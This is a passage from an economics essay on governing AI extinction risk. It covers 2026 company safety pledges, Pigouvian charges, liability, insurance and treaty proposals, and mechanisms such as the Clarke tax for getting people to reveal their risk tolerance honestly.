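However, the games leave out important features of the AI race. They offer no prize for defecting first, which makes them too optimistic about cooperation. They also end after one set of contributions or ten short rounds, whereas the few AI companies watch one another for years and can respond, which could make cooperation easier. Because a student's loss of €15 is not comparable to death, the success rates themselves should not be applied to AI.

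### What companies promised in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The race models predict a condition of this kind. A company far ahead can pause for a while without letting a rival win, but one in a close race may lose its position without reducing the risk. The condition therefore removes the pledge when the race is close, which is when racing is most dangerous.

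"We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published in September by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. A company risks little by accepting evaluators first, because doing so won't put it far behind. A company that slows down alone risks much more. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

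Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the Harris School article that a company may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone because following it alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Such appeals therefore need not be hypocritical, even though the companies could simply stop. Rita might likewise vote for a tax that paid for the efficient safety fund while refusing to give more than $12,000 herself. But a company might also support a rule because it would hurt smaller competitors, and its public statements would probably sound the same either way.

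Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In the experiments, voluntary pledges worked when keeping them was already in each player's interest, and mostly failed otherwise. The auditors could still be useful, because a company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to hurry.

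### Charging developers for everyone's risk

Pigou also proposed taxing harmful activities in proportion to the harm they do to others. For a common risk, the right charge per unit is the sum of everyone's marginal rate of substitution (MRS). If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, a developer would owe Americans $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk.

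Suppose that another month of testing would cost a company $2 billion and lower the risk by 1 in a million. The added safety is worth about $50,000 in total to its 5,000 employees, so the company skips the test. With the charge, testing would reduce what the company owes by $3.4 billion, so it goes ahead. The charge restores the factor N that voluntary decisions leave out. Unlike Lindahl payments, the charge gives the developer the right incentive even if the money does not go to the people at risk, though they may object to not receiving it.

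For a large risk, the rate must rise as the risk grows, because people demand more money to accept each additional increment of risk than the last. Even at a constant rate, the charge for a 1 percent risk would be $34 trillion, which is more than the yearly output of the United States and would in effect be a ban.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others. They point out that tax offices already have auditors and enforcement powers, and that the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority. The revenue could also pay for oversight. But a tax needs something to measure, and a government cannot meter extinction risk as it can a data centre's electricity. A tax on computing power will make companies use less of it, but will not reward them for making the same amount of computing safer.

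Companies may also move to a country without the tax, which Faivre and Cen count among the main limits of AI taxes. For most harms, relocation at least removes the harm from the country that charges the tax. But extinction risk would reach its citizens just as surely from abroad, so the country would lose the industry without reducing that risk.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law makes companies pay for harm after it happens, but only up to what they can afford. If an AI accident killed a million people, damages of $10 million each would come to $10 trillion. No company could pay that, so none has a financial reason to worry about the part of the loss that exceeds its own worth. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the threat of damages gives companies no reason to prevent it.

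The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. If an AI system caused a survivable accident and a court found that the same fault had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, the court would add $34 billion to the damages at American VSLs. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way, that suitable accidents may be hard to find and that judges' estimates would vary wildly. Companies might gain more from hiring good lawyers than from improving safety. The shortage of suitable accidents seems the most serious problem, because a system that became dangerous only when it could no longer be stopped would cause no small accidents first.

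Tan suggests that developers deposit money before release and lose it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In his model, the deposit must be twice the ruin that each developer faces to bring the race to the efficient point. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some reckless releases. His proposal differs from his equation, however, in which a developer loses the deposit when the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, a company with a certificate keeps its deposit even if the certificate is wrong, so the deposit discourages unsafe releases only to the extent that the safety test can detect them.

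Trout proposes compulsory insurance from the government. Any developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a survey of independent experts and developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The government could not compensate anyone after extinction either, so for that risk the insurance is a charge in advance. Trout says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

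The fees that American nuclear plants paid for a similar guarantee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by being more careful. Fees based on estimated risk would reward care, but they could be enormous. If experts attributed to one training run a thousandth of the researchers' median risk estimate of 5 percent, the fee would be $170 billion, using American values of a statistical life. A government that wanted development to continue would be under heavy pressure to use a much lower value of life or estimate of risk.

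Trout proposes spending part of the fees on safety research, which is a public good among developers. The government would top up developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which adds the square roots of all the contributions and squares the total. A project would receive $16 million if four companies each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one company gave $4 million alone. When the four contributions are equal, an extra dollar from one company raises the project's budget by about $4, so each company acts as if it counted the benefit to all four. The formula is open to cheating because one company can pose as several.

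### Agreements between states

National charges and insurance schemes do not bind foreign rivals, so states would also have to agree on restraint. In the race with a loss of 1,000 from ruin, a pause holds if each side trusts the other, because breaking it has a payoff of −15. With a loss of 500, breaking the pause has a payoff of 35, so trust alone is not enough and the agreement needs a penalty greater than 35.

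Barrett and Dannenberg point to trade restrictions as a way to encourage countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in each country's interest once enough others had joined. The MARPOL treaty on oil spills from tankers relied instead on technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. For AI, a similar trade penalty might be losing access to advanced chips or to members' markets. But a state that expects to win a decisive advantage may not care much about lost trade, and a country that makes its own chips would have less to lose.

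Knowing the threshold for catastrophe would help here too. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries that know where the threshold is, provided avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, but that coordination typically collapses when countries don't know.

Inspection can also slow a race, because a leader that can confirm its rival is years from AGI has time to work on safety. But Tan warns that near the end of the race, the trailing state may learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and release an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He proposes an agreement to share the prize. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears when the loser receives about 47 percent of the prize. If the winner gained the total dominance that Tan's model assumes, though, nobody could force it to hand over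 that share.

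## Getting people to reveal their true risk tolerance

Lindahl prices require every person's MRS, and a charge on developers requires the sum, but each person's MRS is known only to her. Samuelson's 1954 paper noted that each person has a selfish interest in sending "false signals" about how much she values a public good. Someone who pretends not to fear a catastrophe gets the same protection as her neighbours and may get a smaller bill. She couldn't gain this way with a private good such as bread, because she would get none if she pretended not to want it.

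Samuelson had no remedy for misreporting. Hammond recounts that Samuelson considered indoctrinating citizens to report their valuations honestly, as a bureaucrat follows a rule, but did not expect them to comply. In the 1970s other economists tried to design taxes that would make it in people's interest to report honestly.

### Which way people lie

Three neighbours, Nora, Omar and Pete, are considering a safety measure that costs $90. It is worth $80 to Nora, $20 to Omar and $10 to Pete, a total of $110, so they should buy it. But if they vote on splitting the cost equally, Omar and Pete will vote against paying $30 each.

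Suppose they instead share the cost in proportion to the benefit each person states. If everyone is honest, Nora pays $65.50. If she says the measure is worth only $61 to her, the stated total is $91, which still covers the cost, and she pays $60.30. Omar can understate his benefit too. If he says $18 while Nora says $61, the total falls to $89 and they all lose the measure. They could also get stuck with everyone stating zero, because Nora would then have to claim $90 to save the measure by herself, and she would pay $90 for something worth $80 to her.

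Lindahl prices give people a reason to tell the same lie. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, show that when a government bases these prices on people's own reports, people generally understate their valuations and the government buys too little. If Amy, one of the five women at the lake, reported her valuation honestly, she would pay $224 for 16 tanks of mosquito spray worth $352 to her, a gain of $128. If she claimed not to mind mosquitoes, the other four would still buy 12.5 tanks, and she would pay nothing for spray worth $297 to her.

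People who are paid to accept a risk have reason to exaggerate their fear of it. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 percent, another year of AI was worth $18,000, and Paula, Miguel and Rita together needed $13,450 to accept the risk. Paula's honest price was $250, but she could demand up to $4,800 before the companies gave up on the extra year. If she and Miguel each added $3,000 to their prices, the total would be $19,450 and the AI would stay off, although all three could have gained from running it.

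People who neither pay nor receive anything when they answer a survey can exaggerate in either direction. Someone who wants AI stopped can tell a pollster she would give up half her income to stop it, and someone who owns AI shares can say he isn't worried at all. The Pew survey on the pace of AI is therefore weak evidence of what Americans would give up to slow AI down.

### A tax on changing the outcome

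Clarke (1971) devised a tax, known as the Clarke mechanism or pivotal mechanism, that removes the reason to lie. Tideman and Tullock (1976) explain it in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* and trace the underlying idea to William Vickrey, who used it for private goods in 1961. Theodore Groves independently discovered a similar method.

The three neighbours first fix each person's share of the cost, say $30. Each then reports what the measure is worth to her, and they buy it if the reports add up to more than the total cost of $90. If one person's report changes the decision the other two would have made without her, she pays an extra tax equal to the net loss this causes them.

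| | Nora | Omar | Pete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the measure | $80 | $20 | $10 | $110 |
| Share of the cost | $30 | $30 | $30 | $90 |
| Value minus share | +$50 | −$10 | −$20 | +$20 |
| The same total for the other two | −$30 | +$30 | +$40 | |
| Extra tax | $30 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Final gain or loss | +$20 | −$10 | −$20 | −$10 |

Without Nora, Omar and Pete would have rejected the measure because it costs the two of them $30 more than it is worth to them. Nora therefore pays an extra $30 in tax, for a total of $60. Omar and Pete pay no extra tax because neither of them changes the decision.

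Nora cannot gain by lying. If she says $61, the neighbours still buy the measure and she still pays $60, because her tax depends only on what Omar and Pete report. If she says $59, they reject the measure and she loses her $20 gain. Pete could block it by claiming it would do him $11 of harm. But his report would then have changed the decision, so he would pay a $40 tax to avoid a $20 loss.

Tideman and Tullock describe the general principle as a choice each person has between accepting what the others would decide and paying an amount equal to the others' net loss to change it. Paying is worthwhile only when her gain exceeds their loss, which is also when the change is efficient. If she reports honestly, the process automatically selects the better option for her, so she does not need to guess what anyone else will report.

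The same method can set an amount, such as how many months a safety test lasts. Each person reports what each additional month is worth to her, and pays for the loss she causes the others by moving the length away from what they would have chosen without her.

### Money that cannot go back

The three neighbours pay $120 for a measure that costs $90. If they throw the extra $30 away, they are $10 worse off as a group than if they had never bought the measure, even though buying it was the efficient decision. They would prefer to get the money back, but a refund would give them a reason to lie again.

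Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and growth is evenly spread. Another year of AI then brings Paula $1,500 and Miguel $1,600, and costs Rita $12,000. The Clarke mechanism stops the AI and charges Rita $3,100, which is exactly enough to compensate the other two. But if Paula expected compensation for her stated loss, she would have a reason to exaggerate it. She could claim that stopping the AI cost her $8,000. The AI would still stop, but Rita's tax would rise to $9,600 and Paula would collect $8,000 instead of $1,500.

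No design can fully solve this problem. Green and Laffont (1979) report their earlier proof that any mechanism that always chooses efficiently and makes the truth each person's best answer, whatever the others say, is equivalent to one in the family Groves described, which includes Clarke's mechanism. Groves and Ledyard credit Leonid Hurwicz with showing that such a mechanism cannot also balance its budget in every case.

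In a large population the waste should be small, because one person's report rarely changes the decision. Tideman and Tullock think the government could divide the money equally among more than about 100 voters with hardly any effect on their honesty. In the case of AI, the exception would be someone with an enormous stake, such as the main owner of an AI company, whose report could change the decision by itself.

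Better cost shares can also remove the tax. If Nora's share were $65, Omar's $16 and Pete's $9, each would gain from the measure and nobody's report would change the decision. But the neighbours would have to set those shares without using the reports, so they would need to know roughly what the measure is worth to each person beforehand.

### Collusion

The Clarke mechanism protects against one liar but not against two who work together. Suppose Omar and Pete each claim that the measure would do him $21 of harm. Including his share of the cost, each reports a loss of $51, which by itself outweighs Nora's gain of $50. The neighbours reject the measure, and neither man pays a tax, because the other's claim would have blocked it anyway.

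Two AI companies could do this on a much larger scale. A delay that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $340 billion to Americans. If both companies had votes and each claimed that the delay would cost it $1 trillion, they would defeat it and pay nothing. The plan is risky, since if one company backed out and reported a modest loss, the other would owe nearly $340 billion. Two very rich opponents of AI could use the same trick to force a delay that was not worth its cost.

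Green and Laffont had earlier suggested asking only a random sample of people as a partial remedy for collusion, because conspirators would not know in advance whether enough of them would be in the sample.

### When the risk is large

The mechanism also assumes that a person's valuation does not depend on how much money she has. That is nearly true for very small risks but not for large ones. Miguel would need more than five times as much money to accept a 10 percent risk as he would pay to avoid it.

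Miguel still has no reason to lie in a yes-or-no decision, but Clarke's method counts only what he would pay to stop the AI system. It would approve a system worth more than people would pay to stop it, even if the owners could not afford to buy the public's consent under a right to be safe. It would also compensate nobody. The method therefore does not avoid the question of who holds the right.

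Tideman and Tullock recognized a milder version of this danger. People could use the mechanism to turn one person's house into a park if the others reported a gain larger than the owner's loss. Tideman and Tullock expected constitutions to limit such proposals, for example by requiring reasonable compensation. For AI, the law could cap the risk that any vote may impose. It could also require compensation, but the amount would have to be standard, because paying people their stated losses would reward them for exaggerating.

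With more than two options, the effect of wealth on valuations makes it harder to define an honest report. Tideman and Tullock give an example with options A, B and C, which could be six months of testing, three months and none. One voter would pay $22 to have B instead of C and $32 to have A instead of B. But he would pay only $50, rather than $54, to have A instead of C, because after paying the first $22 he is poorer and values the next step less. A second voter has the opposite preferences, worth $21, $31 and $51. When the two voters' valuations are added up, A beats B by $1, B beats C by $1, and C beats A by $1, so no option wins. Tideman and Tullock would avoid this by making each voter value all the options on a single scale, which forces him to approximate.

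### Groves and Ledyard's balanced budget

Groves and Ledyard balanced the budget by weakening the honesty requirement. In their scheme, each person says how much to add to or subtract from the others' requests, and the government buys the total. Each person pays a fixed share of the cost, plus a surcharge that grows with the square of the gap between her request and the average of the others', minus a rebate that grows with the disagreement among the others. With three or more people, the surcharges and rebates always cancel out.

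Suppose Nora, Omar and Pete are now buying months of safety testing at $9 a month, with basic shares of $3 each. The first small amount of testing is worth $9 a month to Nora, $6 to Omar and $3 to Pete, and each valuation falls by $1 with every further month. By the Samuelson rule they should buy three months, since further testing is then worth $6, $3 and $0 a month to them, which adds up to the $9 price.

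With a suitable surcharge, Nora asks for two months, Omar for one and Pete for none, which adds up to the efficient three. Nora and Pete pay $10.50 each and Omar pays $6, exactly covering the $27 cost. Omar pays less because his request equals the average of the other two, who disagree widely. Raising her request slightly would cost Nora $6 per extra month, which is what more testing is worth to her, so she has no reason to change it. The marginal costs of $6 for Nora, $3 for Omar and zero for Pete are the Lindahl prices.

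The scheme's weakness is that each person's best request depends on what the others ask for, whereas in the Clarke mechanism honesty is best whatever anyone else does. The result is efficient only once every request is a best response to the others, and the three may need many rounds to get there. Groves and Ledyard did not suggest using their scheme directly, though they report that small groups in Vernon Smith's experiments quickly reached the efficient amount with a simpler version. *Are Groves -- Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example with many people in which the efficient equilibrium exists but may be impossible to reach.

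The scheme can also be very hard on people with unusual preferences. Pete pays $10.50 for testing that is worth only $4.50 to him. Groves and Ledyard note that if everyone except one person has the same tastes, that person gets no rebate. They add that if the others want to spend nearly all their income on the public good, they may bankrupt him without meaning to. That could happen to someone unconcerned about AI in a society terrified of it.

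### When everyone can refuse

Omar and Pete lose money under the Clarke mechanism, and Pete also loses under Groves and Ledyard's. If they could refuse to take part, they would. Many people think that nobody should have to bear a risk of death without consenting to it, and a right to be safe lets each person refuse to take part.

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is costless, people will reach an efficient agreement whoever starts with the right. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed that this fails in large groups when people know only their own valuations. If everyone must agree and valuations are independent, the chance of reaching an efficient agreement to go ahead tends to zero as the group grows. In an example from Mailath and Postlewaite,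 this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

A small case shows how honesty can survive between two people. An AI system adds a 1 in a million risk of death for each of them and is worth $24 to its owner. Each person needs either $5 or $15 to accept the risk, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The owner offers the following terms:

- If both say $5, each receives $12.
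- If one says $5 and the other says $15, they receive $9 and $15.
- If both say $15, the owner drops the system, because he cannot afford $30.

Someone who really needs $5 gains either $7 or $4 by telling the truth, an average of $5.50. If she claims to need $15, she gains $10 half the time and nothing the other half, because her lie prevents the deal. Her average gain is then only $5, so she tells the truth.

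With 340 million people, one person's claim of $15 has practically no effect on whether the system goes ahead. Everyone who needs $5 therefore asks for $15, and the owner must pay everyone $15. If the system is worth $12 per person, going ahead is efficient, because people need only $10 on average. But the owner would have to pay $5.1 billion for a system worth about $4.1 billion, so he abandons it.

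If companies hold a right to develop, the same problem leads to too much risk, because private information favours whoever holds the right when participation is voluntary. Suppose the system is worth only $8 per person to its owner, and the public must raise this sum voluntarily to stop it. Stopping it is efficient, since the risk costs people $10 on average. But those who would pay $15 now claim they would pay only $5, so the public raises too little and the system goes ahead.

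The threat of exclusion can make people more honest about how much they value a shared good, such as a film in a cinema, but nobody can exclude one person from a reduction in extinction risk.

*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) reaches a more hopeful result by dropping the assumption that valuations are independent. The paper's example is the discovery that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer, which made many people more worried about those gases at once. When valuations move together, other people's reports give the government evidence about whether a person's claim is true, and it can use this evidence to discourage lying.

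In Pesendorfer's scheme, people who report harm receive money only if everyone reports it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the share who would be harmed is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. Someone who would be harmed puts the chance that everyone else would be too at about 1 in 500, while someone who would not be harmed puts it at about 1 in 500,000. A payment with an expected value of $10 to the first person is therefore worth only a cent to the second, who gains almost nothing by falsely reporting harm. Pesendorfer proves that with many people, the efficient decision becomes possible even though everyone can refuse.

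Opinions about AI probably move together, since people follow the same research and the same accidents. But the scheme compensates people with a payment they would almost never receive, and only in the worst case. People who dislike gambles would want a higher average payment to make up for the risk. The government must also know how valuations vary together, which is hard when it does not know the valuations themselves.

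### People who do not know their own tolerance

People can also report a wrong valuation without lying. Few have considered how much they would give up to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and a tax that rewards honesty does not help those who have not formed a valuation.

Green and Laffont's *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process* models people who can either spend time or money to discover their true valuation or guess it. Finding out is worthwhile only if their report might change the decision, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

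Suppose that 340 million Americans use the Clarke mechanism to decide on an AI safety programme. Their valuations, net of their tax shares, average zero and have a standard deviation of $1,000. One person would gain a net $1,000 from the programme but doesn't know it, so she reports zero. Her mistake has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of changing the decision and costs her about 1 cent on average, so it isn't worth her spending an evening working out her answer.

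Green and Laffont suggest asking only a random sample, so that each answer counts for more. The same mistake would cost her about $6 on average in a sample of 1,000, and about $20 in a sample of 100. A smaller sample is less representative, so the government has to balance sampling error against the error from mistaken answers. If it cannot tell informed answers from guesses, the best sample size stops growing once the population is large enough, because additional respondents mostly add noise.

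Their argument favours a small random panel that spends some weeks studying AI over a referendum. But Green and Laffont warn that the people who find it easiest to learn their own valuations may have different valuations from the rest. For AI, those people might include engineers who understand the systems well and own shares in the companies that build them. Paying everyone to study does not solve this, because the government cannot check that people have really thought about the question.

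Lying and confusion produce different patterns in survey answers. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about health risks and found that the amount people offer to pay often rises far too little when the risk reduction is larger. Someone who offers $50 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and $60 for one of 1 in 1,000 implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $500,000 in the first answer and $60,000 in the second. She seems to be reacting to the idea of more safety and ignoring the numbers, so she is probably confused rather than lying.

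### How honest people are in practice

The best-known early test is an experiment that the Swedish economist Peter Bohm published in 1972 as *Estimating Demand for Public Goods*. He paid about 200 people in Stockholm 50 kronor each to take part, and asked them how much they would pay to watch a new television comedy. He told most of them that they would see it if the stated amounts covered the cost, but the payment rules varied between groups.

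| What participants would pay | Average stated value (kronor) |
|---|---|
| The full amount they stated | 7.61 |
| A percentage of the amount they stated | 8.84 |
| An amount set by a rule drawn by lot | 7.29 |
| A fixed 5 kronor | 7.73 |
| Nothing, with taxpayers covering the cost | 8.78 |
| Nothing, because the question was hypothetical | 10.19 |

If people had lied as the theory predicts, the first group would have stated much less than the fifth. The difference was only about 15 percent, and Bohm found no statistically significant differences among the first five groups. But the groups had only about 20 to 55 members, so he could easily have missed a moderate amount of lying. He also warned people who had a reason to understate that everyone might miss the programme if many did so. The results are encouraging because they show that people can be fairly honest about a small sum after such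 an appeal, but Bohm did not test whether they would be honest with thousands of dollars at stake.

Groups can also use the Clarke mechanism in practice. Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried it in groups of 10 to 60 people and found it somewhat time-consuming but not otherwise difficult. Many participants liked that it took account of how strongly people felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. Its result differed from a majority vote in about a tenth of the decisions, and these reversals raised efficiency by only 2.25 percent.

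Howard Bowen showed in 1943 that majority voting works well when strong feelings are evenly spread between the two sides, which may explain the small gain Tideman found. Decisions about AI could be much more lopsided, as when Rita stands to lose far more from another year of AI than Paula and Miguel stand to gain.

Most valuations of public goods come from surveys in which nobody pays. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies and found that the hypothetical amount was typically about 1.35 times the real one. The average ratio was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps.

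Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that a question's wording and consequences largely determine whether people have a reason to answer honestly. If respondents care about the result and believe their answers might affect it, a single yes-or-no question about a tax that everyone would have to pay gives them no reason to lie. A question about voluntary donations does, because saying yes may help get the project started and respondents can refuse to give later. Asking people to name the most they would pay also invites them to adjust the figure to influence the decision or their own bill.

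Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested this idea in a field experiment in Quebec, published in 2012. Some participants made choices about a public project that could cost them real money, and others answered survey questions about the same choices. The two groups gave similar valuations when the survey respondents thought their answers had more than a weak chance of affecting policy. Respondents who thought the survey would change nothing gave less reliable answers.

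By these standards, a good survey about AI would describe one safety programme and one tax to each person, ask for a single yes or no, and send the results to a legislature that had promised to consider them. The size of the tax would differ between respondents, so the share who said yes at each level would show how people's valuations varied. Asking separate groups about risk reductions of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would show whether people had understood the numbers.

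Even honest answers to such a survey would be hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to pay $500 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in her risk of death may have a VSL below $5 million, or she may have a VSL of $10 million and think the programme would achieve less than half the reduction the survey claims. The survey could ask how effective she expects the programme to be, but she would face no penalty for answering falsely.
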